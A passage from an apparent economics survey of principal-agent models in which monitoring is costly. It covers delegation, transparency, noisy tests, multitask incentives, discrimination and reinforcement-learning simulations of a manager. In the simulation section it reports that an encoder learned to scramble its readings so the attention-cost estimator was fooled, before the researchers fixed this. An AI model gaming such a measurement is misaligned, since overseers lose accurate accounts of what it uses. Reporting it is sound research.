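An imperfect test can do the same damage. A test that is right less than 80% of the time never changes her decision as long as she expects him to work, so the threat still works. But if the test is right slightly more often than that, it always outweighs the result, and he stops making an effort. The chance that a talented agent does the second job stays at about 65%, so she gains almost nothing in return. A perfect test would raise that chance to 75%, which might or might not make up for the lost effort.

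The example depends on the principal deciding about the second job after the first is over. By then she cares only about finding the best agent and no longer gains from punishing failure. Crémer makes the corresponding point about contracts that can be renegotiated, where better information makes it harder to believe that the parties won't renegotiate. In *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) find that a firm's owner and manager may deliberately restrict what the owner can monitor for this kind of reason. A simple contract therefore doesn't always mean that attention was costly. Mu and colleagues' simulations also include a manager who profits from ignoring effort.

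The principal may also be too harsh. Zhu (2019) considers a principal who monitors in private and whose unverifiable reports determine the agent's pay and dismissal. Some kinds of extra information would let her extract a lot of effort, but very inefficiently. She would like to promise restraint in advance, but the agent has no reason to believe a promise about how she will report.

### Too busy to interfere

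In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent looks for a good project and the principal can overrule him. He has probability e of learning what the possible projects are worth, and she has probability E. Each of them must put in more effort to raise that probability. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only he is informed, she approves his favourite, which is worth b to him and on average αB to her. She doesn't pick a project without information, because some projects are very bad.

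The agent's research matters only when the principal is uninformed, so he continues until its marginal cost reaches

(1 − E)b.

She continues until hers reaches

(1 − αe)B.

If attention becomes more costly for the principal, she learns less and the agent learns more. The next table shows how her payoff changes in an invented example where B and b are both 1, the agent's research costs e²/2 and hers costs λE²/2.

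| Attention price λ | Chance she is informed (α = 0.8) | Chance he is informed (α = 0.8) | Her payoff (α = 0.8) | Her payoff (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 1.8 | 20% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 4.8 | 5% | 95% | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Too high for her to look at all | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A higher cost of attention makes the principal better off if the agent's favourite project is nearly as good for her as her own favourite, and worse off if their interests are far apart.

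When λ is 1 and α is 0.8, a promise never to look would raise the principal's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent wouldn't believe it, because a first glance at the projects would take the principal almost no effort and might turn up a better one. Aghion and Tirole remark that a resolution to play golf instead would be no more credible. Taking on too many subordinates is more convincing. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm of optimal size is always overloaded, meaning that the last person hired would cost more than he brings in if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. He is worth hiring because his presence leaves the boss less time to overrule the others, who then show more initiative.

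The principal can also give the agent the right to decide. In the example, she then gets 0.8 or 0.3 at every attention price in the table, if her favourite project is worth the same fraction α to him as his is to her. A boss with many subordinates can also build a reputation for stepping in only when a lot is at stake, which lets her stay informed without discouraging them.

This depends on the principal's attention making the agent's work redundant. In models of hidden effort, both parties know beforehand what the agent ought to do, so closer monitoring makes him more likely to do it. Here neither knows beforehand which project is good, and if the principal finds out for herself, the agent's research is wasted. The basic model also gives him a fixed wage. When Aghion and Tirole let her reward him for a profitable project, a higher reward makes him search harder and gives her less reason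 to check, so pay can partly replace her ignorance as a way to motivate him.

### Watching decisions instead of results

A principal who never interferes can still distort the agent's choices by judging him. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studies an expert who wants to appear able and whose pay does not depend on results. The principal can observe the expert's decision, its result, or both.

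Prat's example can be framed as a choice between buying and selling a share, each equally likely to be right. Half of all experts are good. When buying is right, a good expert always forms the impression "buy". When selling is right, a good expert's impression is no more accurate than a coin toss, and a bad expert's impression is no better than that in either case. An expert whose impression is "buy" is therefore good with probability 3/5, and one whose impression is "sell" is good with probability 1/3.

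Suppose the principal sees both the decision and the result, and believes that the expert follows his impression. If he buys, she thinks he is good with probability 2/3 when he turns out to be right and 1/2 when he turns out to be wrong. If he sells, the probabilities are 1/2 when he is right and 0 when he is wrong. Buying never looks worse than selling, whichever was right, so he buys even when his impression is to sell. In equilibrium, all experts make the same choice whatever their impressions, so they are right half the time and she learns nothing about their ability.

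If she sees only whether he was right, she puts the probability that he is good at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. The expert can then raise her opinion of him only by being right, so he follows his impression and succeeds 5/8 of the time. Hiding his decision from her improves his choices and also lets her learn something about his ability.

Prat points out that this result depends on the lack of a long-term contract. It also requires one impression to be much stronger evidence of ability than the other. If a good expert had the wrong impression at most a quarter of the time when selling was right, instead of half the time, he could follow his impressions in full view, and the principal would gain by seeing everything. Prat finds that she most wants, beforehand, to have the decision hidden from her in the cases where seeing it afterwards would tell her most about the expert,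 so she can't rely on her own restraint to keep from looking.

Prat cites a comparison of American investment funds as consistent with the theory. Pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors watched them closely and discussed strategy with their managers. Mutual fund investors mostly looked at yearly returns. The two kinds of fund may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that observing strategies caused the gap.

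*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that observing results can also be harmful when one mistake does more harm than another. Suppose an official thinks a flood is 20% likely, and a flood without an evacuation would be a disaster. He should order the evacuation. But if people will judge him by whether he was right, he may prefer to do nothing, because there will probably be no flood.

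### Voters who notice decisions before results

Voters are principals with little reason to pay attention, because a single vote rarely decides an election. They may also notice the wrong thing. In Prat's example of a health reform, the main provisions are public immediately, but the effects take years to appear.

The share-trading example also applies to a politician choosing between two policies. Suppose voters have independent chances of learning the result and his decision. If they always learn the result, he follows his own judgment as long as they notice his decision no more than about 29% of the time. If they learn the result only half the time, the limit falls to about 15%. Making news about decisions easier to get can therefore lead to worse policy, while making news about results easier to get lets voters observe decisions more often without making politicians conform. Prat proves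 more generally that this limit never falls when results become easier to observe.

These probabilities are fixed in Prat's model. Voters who chose what to read would have the same commitment problem as any other principal, because once a politician has acted, knowing his decision helps them judge him. Rules that delay disclosure can take this choice away from them. Prat reports that more than 30 countries have open-government codes, and that all of these codes allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress.

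### A test that is too precise

Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, find a similar problem in the screening of applicants. An applicant of quality θ can prepare for a test, raising his expected score by e at a cost of e/θ, so the same increase costs a better applicant less. His preparation is worth nothing to the principal. She sees a noisy version of his score and approves him if it exceeds her standard. Approval is worth 1 to him. In their numerical example, quality is equally likely to be anything between 5 and 15, and approving an applicant is worth θ − 11 to her, so she wants to approve only applicants whose quality is above 11.

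With a more precise test, fewer applicants pass without preparing and fewer fail after preparing. But because preparation becomes a surer way to pass, more people prepare, and the additional ones are all below 11 and therefore unqualified. When the test is already precise, luck hardly affects the results, so more precision mainly lets more unqualified applicants pass.

With one type of noise that Si and Zhou use, the principal's payoff is highest, at about 0.46, when the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.7. The payoff drops to 0.33 at a standard deviation of 1.8, and to 0.28 as the noise disappears and every applicant above 7.8 prepares and passes. Approving exactly the applicants above 11 would give her 0.8.

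The principal's standard is too low, but she cannot hold to a higher one. If only qualified applicants prepared, a score just below the standard would probably belong to an unlucky qualified applicant, so she would want to approve that applicant. Applicants foresee this, and some unqualified ones start to prepare. The standard settles at the level where so many unqualified applicants prepare that she no longer gains by approving someone with a borderline score.

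If the principal can commit to a standard, more precision always helps her. With no noise, a standard of 11 would deter everyone below 11, because preparing would cost them more than approval is worth. Competition for a single vacancy can have the same effect as commitment, because she takes the applicant with the higher score and has no standard to lower.

Suppose instead that she cannot commit and chooses the test's precision in private. She picks the most precise test available, because it helps her whatever the applicants do, and they prepare accordingly. She would do better to commit publicly to a noisier test, though Si and Zhou show that committing to a standard is worth more. They also mention that a cost of precision could serve as commitment. If applicants know that attention is costly for her, they can expect a noisier test, and fewer unqualified ones will prepare. But this cost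 may not lead her to the best level of precision, and she still bears the cost of whatever precision she chooses.

The pitfall also depends on the principal making a yes-or-no decision, which leads some applicants to switch from no preparation to a great deal. Si and Zhou contrast this with a case where the reward rises steadily with the score. In that case, greater precision makes everyone prepare somewhat more, but the scores still become more informative.

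### Control that offends the agent

Agents may also resent control itself. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this in a laboratory game in which the principal could impose a minimum performance before the agent chose how much to do for her. Most agents did less when she imposed one, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

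The principal's payoff did not steadily rise or fall as control became stricter. Suppose an agent would do 20 units of work if the principal trusted him, but only the required minimum if she controlled him. She would then lose 15 units by setting a minimum of 5, but gain 5 units by setting a minimum of 25. So weak control can be worse for her than either no control or strict control.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about attention, because a minimum requirement restricts the agent without giving the principal any information. It does suggest an exception to the rule that a principal with full commitment cannot lose from more information. If her decision to monitor the agent offends him, he may still be offended even if she promises to ignore what she finds.

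The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. In a field experiment with nearly 3,000 households, Landry, Lange and colleagues found little sign that explicit incentives, such as conditional rewards and punishments, have hidden costs (*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*).

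## Who gets watched when there are several agents or tasks?

A principal with several agents has to divide her attention among them, so each agent's pay and effort depend on how many others she has to watch, even if the agents' work is unrelated.

In the earlier example, effort costs the agent 1 and is worth 1.8 to the principal, who commits to a test and a bonus. If she no longer pays for attention but has a fixed stock of 0.69 bits, she can give each of two agents an 83% accurate test and a bonus of 1.51. If she hires a third, the tests are only 77% accurate, so she has to raise each bonus to 1.83. Each agent's rent rises from 0.26 to 0.41 only because she divides her attention among more agents.

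With a fourth agent, the principal would keep 1.01 in total if she watched all four equally, but 1.16 if she watched three and offered the fourth no bonus. So she ignores one of the four, who shirks and earns no rent. The agents are identical, so she doesn't care which one she ignores.

### Rating a team instead of its members

A busy principal can also rate agents together. Li and Yang extend their model to two agents whose performance data are independent, so the principal learns nothing about one agent's effort from the other's data. If attention were free, the principal would pay each agent based only on that agent's data.

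Each pair of performance records can be plotted as a point on a square. The point's horizontal position shows how strong the evidence is that the first agent worked, and its vertical position shows the same for the second. A rating system divides the square into regions and assigns a pair of wages to each. Li and Yang prove that in the best system every region is a convex polygon, a shape with straight edges and no dents. Otherwise, as with the cutoffs for a single agent, the principal could swap points between regions and get the same effort for less pay.

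To rate each agent separately as good or bad, the principal has to draw a vertical and a horizontal line, which makes four regions. With only two regions, she draws one line. If it slopes downward, the agents earn or miss their bonuses together, as a team, and strong evidence about one can make up for weaker evidence about the other. If it slopes upward, one agent wins when the other loses, as in a tournament. When the attention cost depends on the number of regions and is high enough, the principal prefers two regions to four and gives up individual evaluation.

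Li and Yang solve a one-agent case in which pay w gives satisfaction √w and effort reduces satisfaction by c. With two such agents, separate two-grade ratings bring total expected pay to 54c². The best team rule that treats the agents alike raises this to about 114c², because each agent's bonus then depends partly on the other's luck. An even tournament raises it to 144c². The principal would prefer the team rule to separate ratings only if the two extra regions that separate ratings need cost her more than about 60c², which exceeds the total expected pay under those ratings.

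In 1972, Alchian and Demsetz connected team production to the difficulty of measuring each individual's contribution. Li and Yang present their result as a formal version of that thesis and of a similar one by Lazear and Rosen. Earlier models explained group pay by links between the agents' work, such as shared luck, but in Li and Yang's model the cost of attention is enough to explain it. They also cite survey evidence that firms with less access to information technology rely more on group evaluation than otherwise similar firms, though they leave establishing technology's role to future work.

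### Which task should the principal measure?

An agent with several tasks can shift his effort to whichever pays best. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Similarly, a factory worker who earns a fixed amount per item may make more items of lower quality, or neglect his machine.

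Suppose an agent has two tasks and cares how much he works in total, but not which task he works on. The principal can measure only the first. If she pays any bonus for it, he will abandon the second, because an hour spent on the first pays more. If she needs both done and he will do some work without a bonus, she may do best to pay a fixed wage, even though she can measure the first task well. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it for the agent's time.

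The principal can avoid some of this conflict by dividing the tasks differently between agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, with two agents, she should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, even if the agents are identical. She can then offer the first agent strong incentives without drawing effort away from the tasks she can't measure well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom take the precision of each measure as given. Gil and Mondria (2008), in *Managerial Attention Allocation in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, let the principal choose it by dividing a fixed amount of attention between two tasks. The effort cost of each task is separate, so the tasks compete only for her attention. If she spends k units on a task, her reading of his effort has variance

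σ² = 1/k^δ,

where δ determines the returns to attention. When the value of the agent's work is proportional to his effort, the best incentive on each task, measured as extra pay per unit of performance, is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²),

where r is his aversion to risk. With a quadratic effort cost, his effort also equals α, and the task produces a joint surplus of α/2. The next table applies these formulas with r equal to 1.

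| Attention available | δ | Efforts with an equal split | Surplus | Efforts if she watches one task | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.40 |

In the second row, doubling the attention on a task makes the reading four times as precise, so splitting attention equally tells the principal little about either task. She does better by watching only one task and offering no incentive for the other, even though the two are equally valuable. Returns to attention might increase like this if she has to learn how a job is done before she can learn much from watching it. With more attention available, as in the third row, she splits it equally again.

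The principal completely neglects one task only under the assumption that she learns nothing about a task she does not watch. If she had some free information about it, she would offer a weak incentive instead of none. Gil and Mondria also find that she always divides her attention equally if the value of the work is the product of the two efforts, because neglecting either task would make the other worthless.

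In this model, a task that gets more attention also gets a stronger incentive. In the earlier examples, a larger bonus made up for less attention because the principal wanted a fixed level of effort. Here she also chooses how much effort to ask for, and she asks for less where she can't measure it well.

Identical tasks can receive unequal attention even if the returns to attention are decreasing. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016), in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, model a firm whose staff share the same goal but have to coordinate their work. An employee can adapt his task to new conditions only if his colleagues listen to him, and once he does adapt it, they need to hear what he has changed. They lose little by ignoring someone who has to stick to the plan. When attention is scarce, the firm therefore does best to concentrate it on a few tasks. No one in this model is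 tempted to shirk, so unequal attention can arise without incentive problems.

Li and Yang find that a principal who insists on high effort in every task should focus attention on the tasks the agent is most tempted to shirk. Their example is a cashier who has to scan items and be friendly to customers. The firm combines scanner data and customer feedback into one rating. If the cashier is reluctant to be friendly, the rating should depend mostly on the feedback.

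Li and Yang then simulate an improvement in the scanner data, with the number of ratings fixed at two. The cashier becomes more afraid to neglect scanning, and so more tempted to neglect the customers. The firm should therefore shift attention from the scanner data to the feedback. In Gil and Mondria's model, by contrast, the principal pays more attention to a task that is easier to monitor, as long as returns to attention are not too strongly increasing. She can accept less effort on the other task, but Li and Yang's firm cannot.

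### Two identical workers and one promotion

Unequal attention can also create a difference between people who start out the same. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, Echenique and Li (2022) study a principal who must promote one of two workers, Michael and Wendy. Each is either productive or unproductive, and effort makes a worker more likely to be productive. Promotion is worth 1 to the worker, and promoting a productive worker is worth 1 to the principal. She cannot see effort or productivity, but she can learn about productivity, with each nat of information reducing her payoff by λ. The workers choose their efforts without seeing how she will compare them.

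Economists had two main explanations for discrimination by unprejudiced employers. In Arrow's, employers expect one group not to invest in skills, and its members don't invest because they expect poor treatment. In Phelps's, employers have better information about one group than another, usually for reasons outside the model. Echenique and Li combine the two by letting the principal choose her information.

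In the example, Michael works and is productive with probability 0.8, while Wendy shirks and is productive with probability 0.6. The attention price is 0.3. The principal's best rule is as follows.

| Who is more productive? | Probability | Chance that Michael gets the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Wendy | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Michael is the safer choice, so the principal saves attention by usually promoting him unless Wendy is clearly better. The principal hardly needs to tell whether Michael is ahead or the two are equal. The promoted worker is productive 90% of the time, compared with 92% if attention were free.

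This rule gives Michael more reason to work. If Wendy is unproductive, becoming productive moves him from a tie to a lead and raises his chance by 0.24. If she is productive, it moves him from behind to a tie and raises his chance by 0.65. Effort makes him 0.2 more likely to be productive, so it raises his chance of promotion by

0.2 × (0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.65),

or 0.098 before rounding. Wendy usually faces a productive rival, so her effort would usually achieve only a tie, which she would probably lose. The same formula gives her a gain of about 0.065. (Echenique and Li print 0.081, which doesn't match their formula.) If effort costs between 0.065 and 0.098, he works, she doesn't, and the principal has good reason to favour him. The unequal treatment sustains itself, and it could equally have favoured Wendy.

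The principal may still prefer a different equilibrium. If effort costs 0.07, there is also an equilibrium in which she treats the workers equally and both work. Her payoff there is 0.90 after attention costs, compared with 0.85 when she favours Michael.

### When the principal prefers to discriminate

Echenique and Li prove that an equilibrium with equal treatment always exists. In this equilibrium, both workers work if the attention cost λ is below a threshold and shirk if it is above. A discriminatory equilibrium exists only for an intermediate range of λ. Under further conditions, this range extends above the threshold, and in that part of the range discrimination is most profitable for the principal.

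An invented example meets these conditions. Suppose effort costs 0.04 and raises the probability of being productive from 0.7 to 0.8.

| Attention price λ | Equal treatment | Discriminatory equilibrium | Principal's best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.26 | both work | none | equal treatment |
| 0.26 to 0.455 | both work | one works | equal treatment |
| 0.455 to 0.50 | both shirk | one works | discrimination |
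| Above 0.50 | both shirk | none | equal treatment |

At λ = 0.48, the principal's payoff is 0.84 if she favours one worker and 0.79 if she treats them equally. Favouring one gets her some effort instead of none. It also takes less attention, 0.118 nats instead of 0.145, because workers who both shirk are equally promising and she has to compare them carefully. She would do better if both worked, but at this λ she doesn't compare equally treated workers closely enough to make effort worthwhile for them.

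Lowering the cost of attention can therefore lead to discrimination. If λ falls from 0.6 to 0.48, the principal can begin to favour one worker, and this is ruled out only once λ falls below 0.26. Echenique and Li apply this result to training that asks managers to deliberate before they judge their staff. Such training might reduce bias in one firm and increase it in another. That would fit the training's mixed record, but so would many other explanations.

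Discrimination is the best outcome for the favoured worker and the worst for the other. At λ = 0.48, the favoured worker gets the promotion 67% of the time. Under equal treatment, both workers prefer the outcome where both shirk to the one where both work, since each has an even chance of promotion either way.

Discrimination would become easier to sustain if the principal could commit in advance to a rule for comparing the workers. In the range where she already prefers to discriminate, she would either keep the same rule or switch to another unequal rule that makes both of them work.

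The same mechanism can produce occupational stereotypes when there are two jobs to fill. In an extension of the model, each worker can invest in the skill for either job. If the jobs are similar enough in costs and rewards, then over an intermediate range of attention prices Michael invests in one skill and Wendy in the other, and the principal favours each for the matching job. This outcome is the most profitable for her when the jobs come up equally often and attention is too costly to motivate both workers to invest in both skills, because she gets a worker with each skill and rarely has to compare them closely.

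### What a promotion quota does

Echenique and Li consider a quota that requires the principal to promote members of each group equally often on average. They show that it eliminates the discriminatory equilibrium, leaves equal treatment unchanged and creates no new equilibrium. In an earlier model by Coate and Loury, a quota could instead lead employers to patronize the disadvantaged group, whose members then invested even less.

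To see why that doesn't happen here, suppose that Michael works and Wendy shirks under the quota. To promote them equally often, the principal has to favour Wendy when they are equally productive. The chances of promotion therefore change more when a tie becomes a lead for Michael than when it becomes a lead for Wendy. Michael can turn a tie into a lead for himself only if Wendy is unproductive, and Wendy can turn his lead into a tie only if he is productive. If the success probabilities with and without effort add up to more than 1, Michael is more likely to be productive than Wendy is to be unproductive, so effort raises her chance of promotion by more than it raises his. If Michael has enough reason to work, so does Wendy, which contradicts the assumption that she shirks.

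The quota's effect on output depends on the attention price λ. In the example with an effort cost of 0.04, a quota at λ = 0.4 would move the workers from the discriminatory equilibrium to one in which both work, and the principal would gain. At λ = 0.48, both would shirk under the quota, and her payoff would fall from 0.84 to 0.79. The worker she had discriminated against would gain in both cases.

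If the probabilities add up to 1 or less, identical workers generally have no discriminatory equilibrium. The principal's preference also depends on the workers competing for a single promotion. If she could reward each worker separately, one way of treating a worker would generally be most profitable, and she would use it for both.

The results also depend on how attention is priced. Under the per-bit price, comparing two workers takes less attention when the principal already expects one to be better. Echenique and Li also try a price based on fixed odds that are the same for both workers, as Denti and colleagues recommend for information that someone has to produce, and find that no discriminatory equilibrium exists. If the principal instead pays a flat fee to learn one worker's productivity, a discriminatory equilibrium can still exist, but it is never her most profitable outcome. The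 argument that discrimination is profitable therefore applies better to a manager who judges her staff from information she already has than to a firm that buys a standard assessment of each candidate.

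## What did simulations of an inattentive manager find?

A manager may employ several workers for months and be able to observe both their output and their effort. Models with all these features are very hard to solve on paper, because what the manager learns today affects the wages she sets tomorrow, and the workers try to influence what she learns. In 2022, Mu and colleagues instead simulated the problem by training a manager and workers with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring it higher rewards. Researchers had used this method to study tax policy, but usually with simulated people who could use all their information without effort.

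### Making a program pay for attention

The manager's program receives her profit minus λ times the amount of information her decision uses. Calculating this amount exactly would require the probability of everything she might observe, which is rarely available in a large simulation. Mu and colleagues estimate it with a second program, a *discriminator*.

The discriminator sees pairs that each consist of an observation and an action. Some pairs come straight from the simulation. In the others, the actions have been shuffled, so they have nothing to do with the observations next to them. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds apart. If both are equally common, the odds that a pair is real are

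p(a, o) / (p(a) · p(o)),

where a is the action and o the observation. The logarithm of these odds, averaged over the real pairs, is the mutual information.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or shirk, and the manager pays him if a 90% accurate test indicates that he worked. The pair "worked, paid" makes up 45% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so the odds that it is real are 1.8 to 1, and the base-2 logarithm of those odds is 0.85 bits. The pair "worked, unpaid" makes up 5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, which gives −2.32 bits. The two pairs in which he shirked give the same two values. The average over the real pairs is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.53 bits, which matches the formula for mutual information.

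The manager can also have several sources of information, or *channels*, each with its own attention price. An *encoder* adds noise to each channel before the part of the program that sets wages can use it. The encoded reading is

y = o + μ + σε,

where ε is random noise and the program chooses the shift μ and the amount of noise σ. A noisier reading contains less information and costs less. The program also has a memory, so the manager does not have to pay twice for what she already knows.

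When the discriminator did not have access to the memory, the encoder learned to scramble its readings so that they looked almost unrelated to the observations, although the program could still use the memory to decode them. The manager therefore got her information at almost no attention cost. Mu and colleagues fixed this by giving the discriminator the memory as well. They also made the discriminators learn ten times as fast as the manager, so that the estimates could keep up with her changing behaviour.

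### Why randomness is not the same as inattention

Many reinforcement-learning programs already include an entropy term, which rewards a program for acting randomly. (Li and Yang's monitoring cost, by contrast, rises with the entropy of a rating.) The term might seem a reasonable stand-in for an attention cost, because an inattentive manager also makes random mistakes. It is also easier to calculate, because it needs only the probabilities of the actions.

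But a manager who always pays nothing is completely predictable and needs no attention to follow that policy. Its mutual information is zero, while the entropy term penalizes it. Mu and colleagues compared the two penalties. As the penalty on mutual information grew, the manager's payoff fell toward what she would get by always paying nothing. With a strong entropy term, it fell well below that level, although she could have reached that level without any attention. Her payments became far more random, and she made average pay rise more steeply with output to overcome the randomness.

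### One worker and one period

The simplest simulation has one manager and one worker. She commits to a pay schedule, he chooses his effort e, and output z follows the rule

p(z | e) = 0.7 if z = e, and 0.7^|z − e| / (0.3c) otherwise,

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Output therefore matches effort 70% of the time, and each further step away from it is 30% less likely than the one before.

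For each level of output, the manager chooses an average payment and how much the payment varies at random. The variation stands for her uncertainty about what he produced. Her payoff is

z − w − λ · I(w; z),

where w is his pay, so she pays for attention to his output and never sees his effort. His satisfaction is 1 − 1/w, minus his effort. Raising his pay from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to his satisfaction, and raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.25.

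The worker does not always choose the best effort for himself. He chooses each level with a probability proportional to

e^(β × expected satisfaction),

where the e in front is the mathematical constant and β measures how reliably he finds the better option. If one level of effort would give him 0.5 more than another, he prefers it by odds of about 4.5 to 1 when β is 3 and 12 to 1 when β is 5.

Mu and colleagues compared the pay schedules at attention prices (λ) of 0, 1 and 3. As λ rose, pay depended less on output and the manager earned less. The worker's satisfaction rose with λ over a range of values, and this range tended to be wider when he chose his effort more reliably. The worker's gain cannot last at very high λ, for the same reason that the agent's rent disappeared in the two-action example. Mu and colleagues believed this gain was a new finding, though Li and Yang had already proved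 a related result about expected pay.

The schedules also closely matched the formula that Mirrlees derived in 1976 for a principal who pays for a less noisy reading of output. The fit had an r² of at least 0.98 at every β, where 1 is a perfect match, but this is limited support because the formula has four adjustable numbers and could follow most smooth, rising curves. A stricter check is whether the fit recovers the worker's true risk aversion, which was 2. It gave 2.19 when β was 5, but the estimate tended to rise with β. Mirrlees's theory doesn't address that trend because it assumes the agent always makes the best choice.

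### Why erratic workers get flatter pay

When attention was free, the pay schedules hardly depended on how reliably the worker chose his effort. As attention became more costly, the schedules flattened faster for erratic workers than for reliable ones, and the manager's profit fell faster too. She also attended less to erratic workers.

Mu and colleagues explain that an erratic worker responds less to incentives, so the manager gains less by tying his pay to his output. The per-bit price of attention gives her a second reason to weaken that tie. Suppose she pays a bonus whenever output is high. If a reliable worker produces high output 90% of the time, she needs 0.47 bits of information about his output to pay the bonus correctly. If an erratic worker produces it half the time, she needs a full bit, so her attention costs about twice as much. A price that doesn't depend on what she expects,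 as Denti and colleagues recommend, would remove this second effect. The simulations do not show how much of the flattening would remain.

The noise in the worker's choices and output does rule out the free perfect test that per-bit pricing can otherwise allow.

### Four workers and five periods

The larger simulation has four workers. Each has one of five ability levels, which the manager cannot see and which stays the same for all five periods. At the start of each period, she sets an hourly wage w for each worker. He then chooses his hours h and his effort e, and produces

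z = h(ν + e),

where ν is his ability. An hour of hard work by a less able worker can therefore produce as much as an easier hour by a more able one. His satisfaction is

u(wh) − k h^α (1 + e),

where u is his satisfaction from income and k and α are constants. Effort makes each hour more tiring without raising his pay in that period. His only reason for it is that the manager may think he is more able and pay him more later, so the incentive disappears by the last period.

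The manager sees the hours and the team's total output without using any attention. Seeing each worker's output or effort does take attention, and the two carry separate penalties. The training ran for about 31 million simulated five-period jobs, and Mu and colleagues repeated it 20 times from different random starting points.

The manager learned to pay the most attention to output at the beginning, when she could still use information about ability in every later period. This early burst of attention was larger in simulations with more periods. She also paid less attention to effort when output was harder to observe, because she can tell little about a worker's ability from his effort unless she also knows what he produced.

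The two attention prices had nearly opposite effects.

| As attention becomes more costly | To output | To effort |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | closer together and higher on average | about the same |
| Effort | mostly lower | higher |
| Output | the same or lower | higher |
| Workers' average satisfaction | higher | lower |
| Manager's profit before attention costs | lower | higher |

### Similar wages for different workers

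A manager who gives little attention to individual output cannot easily tell the workers apart, so she pays them more similar wages, and the least able gain while the most able lose. Less able workers put in more hours at their higher wages, but effort mostly falls, presumably because workers have less to gain from impressing a manager who is less likely to notice. Profit falls because she has moved pay away from the workers whose hours are worth the most to her.

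The rise in average wages is harder to explain. Mu and colleagues suggest a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which overpaying a less able worker does less harm than underpaying an able one. But their formulas do not give this result in the last period, when nobody has a reason to exert effort. Suppose that two workers produce 4 and 6 per hour, and that each works a number of hours equal to his hourly wage. A manager who can tell them apart pays them 2 and 3, while a manager who can't tell them apart pays both 2.5, which is the same on average. She then overpays one worker by 0.5 and underpays the other by 0.5, and each mistake costs her 0.25. In the model, hours are proportional to a fixed power of the wage, so the best common wage is always the average of the two separate wages. The higher average pay must come from how the manager and workers affect each other's behaviour in earlier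 periods, or from imperfect learning.

### Working harder for the same pay

When effort is hard to observe but output isn't, each worker has a reason to work harder, even though they would be better off if none of them did. For example, suppose two workers with abilities of 4 and 6 have a job that lasts two periods. Neither exerts any effort in the second period, so the manager wants to pay them half their abilities, or 2 and 3.

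If neither exerts effort in the first period either, they produce 4 and 6 per hour and she can tell which worker is more able. But the less able worker can add 2 units of effort and also produce 6. If she can't see effort, she might pay both of them 2.5, so he gains 0.5 an hour at his colleague's expense. The more able worker can respond by adding 2 units as well. They now produce 6 and 8, so she can tell them apart again and their wages return to 2 and 3, though both are working harder.

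Neither worker can stop making the effort without losing pay. By now the manager expects 2 units of effort from everyone and subtracts them when she estimates ability. If the less able worker stopped, he would produce 4, she would estimate his ability at 2, and his wage would fall to 1. If the more able one stopped, she would estimate his ability at 4 and pay him 2 instead of 3. Each keeps up the effort as long as it bothers him less than losing 1 an hour.

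In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Simulations Using Rationally Inattentive Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the work, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) compare these incentives to a prisoner's dilemma. In the simulation, workers of different abilities raised their effort by similar amounts as effort became harder for the manager to observe. The manager got the extra output for about the same wages. The effect disappeared when individual output was also hard to observe, because extra effort could no longer make anyone look more able.

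This is the reverse of Halac and Prat's result, in which workers work less hard when they doubt that the manager is attentive. In their model, the manager notices good work only if she is attentive, while in these simulations she notices it but cannot tell whether it comes from effort or ability.

### Why the manager still watches effort

The manager's profit is higher when effort is expensive to observe, but she still has a reason to observe it. Once the workers have exerted effort, observing it helps her work out their abilities and set better wages for the remaining periods. She would gain by promising not to look, as in some models where a principal benefits from knowing less, but she would be tempted to break the promise. A high attention price removes much of that temptation.

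Mu and colleagues set out to find the manager's best strategy when the workers respond to it as well as they can, but their training can fall short of it. If she could commit to a strategy, then even with free attention she could ignore effort, as a manager facing a high price of attention does, and earn the higher profit. The trained manager doesn't do this because the learning rule improves the wages she sets, given the workers' current behaviour, without accounting for how they would eventually learn to behave if she stopped looking. The larger simulation is therefore better read as a model of a manager who cannot commit. In the one-period model, by contrast, the program recalculates the worker's response to each pay schedule it tries, so her commitment is built in.

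### How far the results can be trusted

Even without commitment, the training is not guaranteed to have reached an equilibrium, in which neither the manager nor any worker could do better by changing strategy alone. The outcome is repeatable, since 20 runs gave similar results, but every run could have stopped short of an equilibrium in the same way. A direct test would hold every strategy fixed except the manager's or one worker's, and check whether further training raised that player's payoff. In the larger simulation, Mu and colleagues also rewarded both sides for some randomness so that they would explore, and this reward could pull their behaviour away from the best choices.

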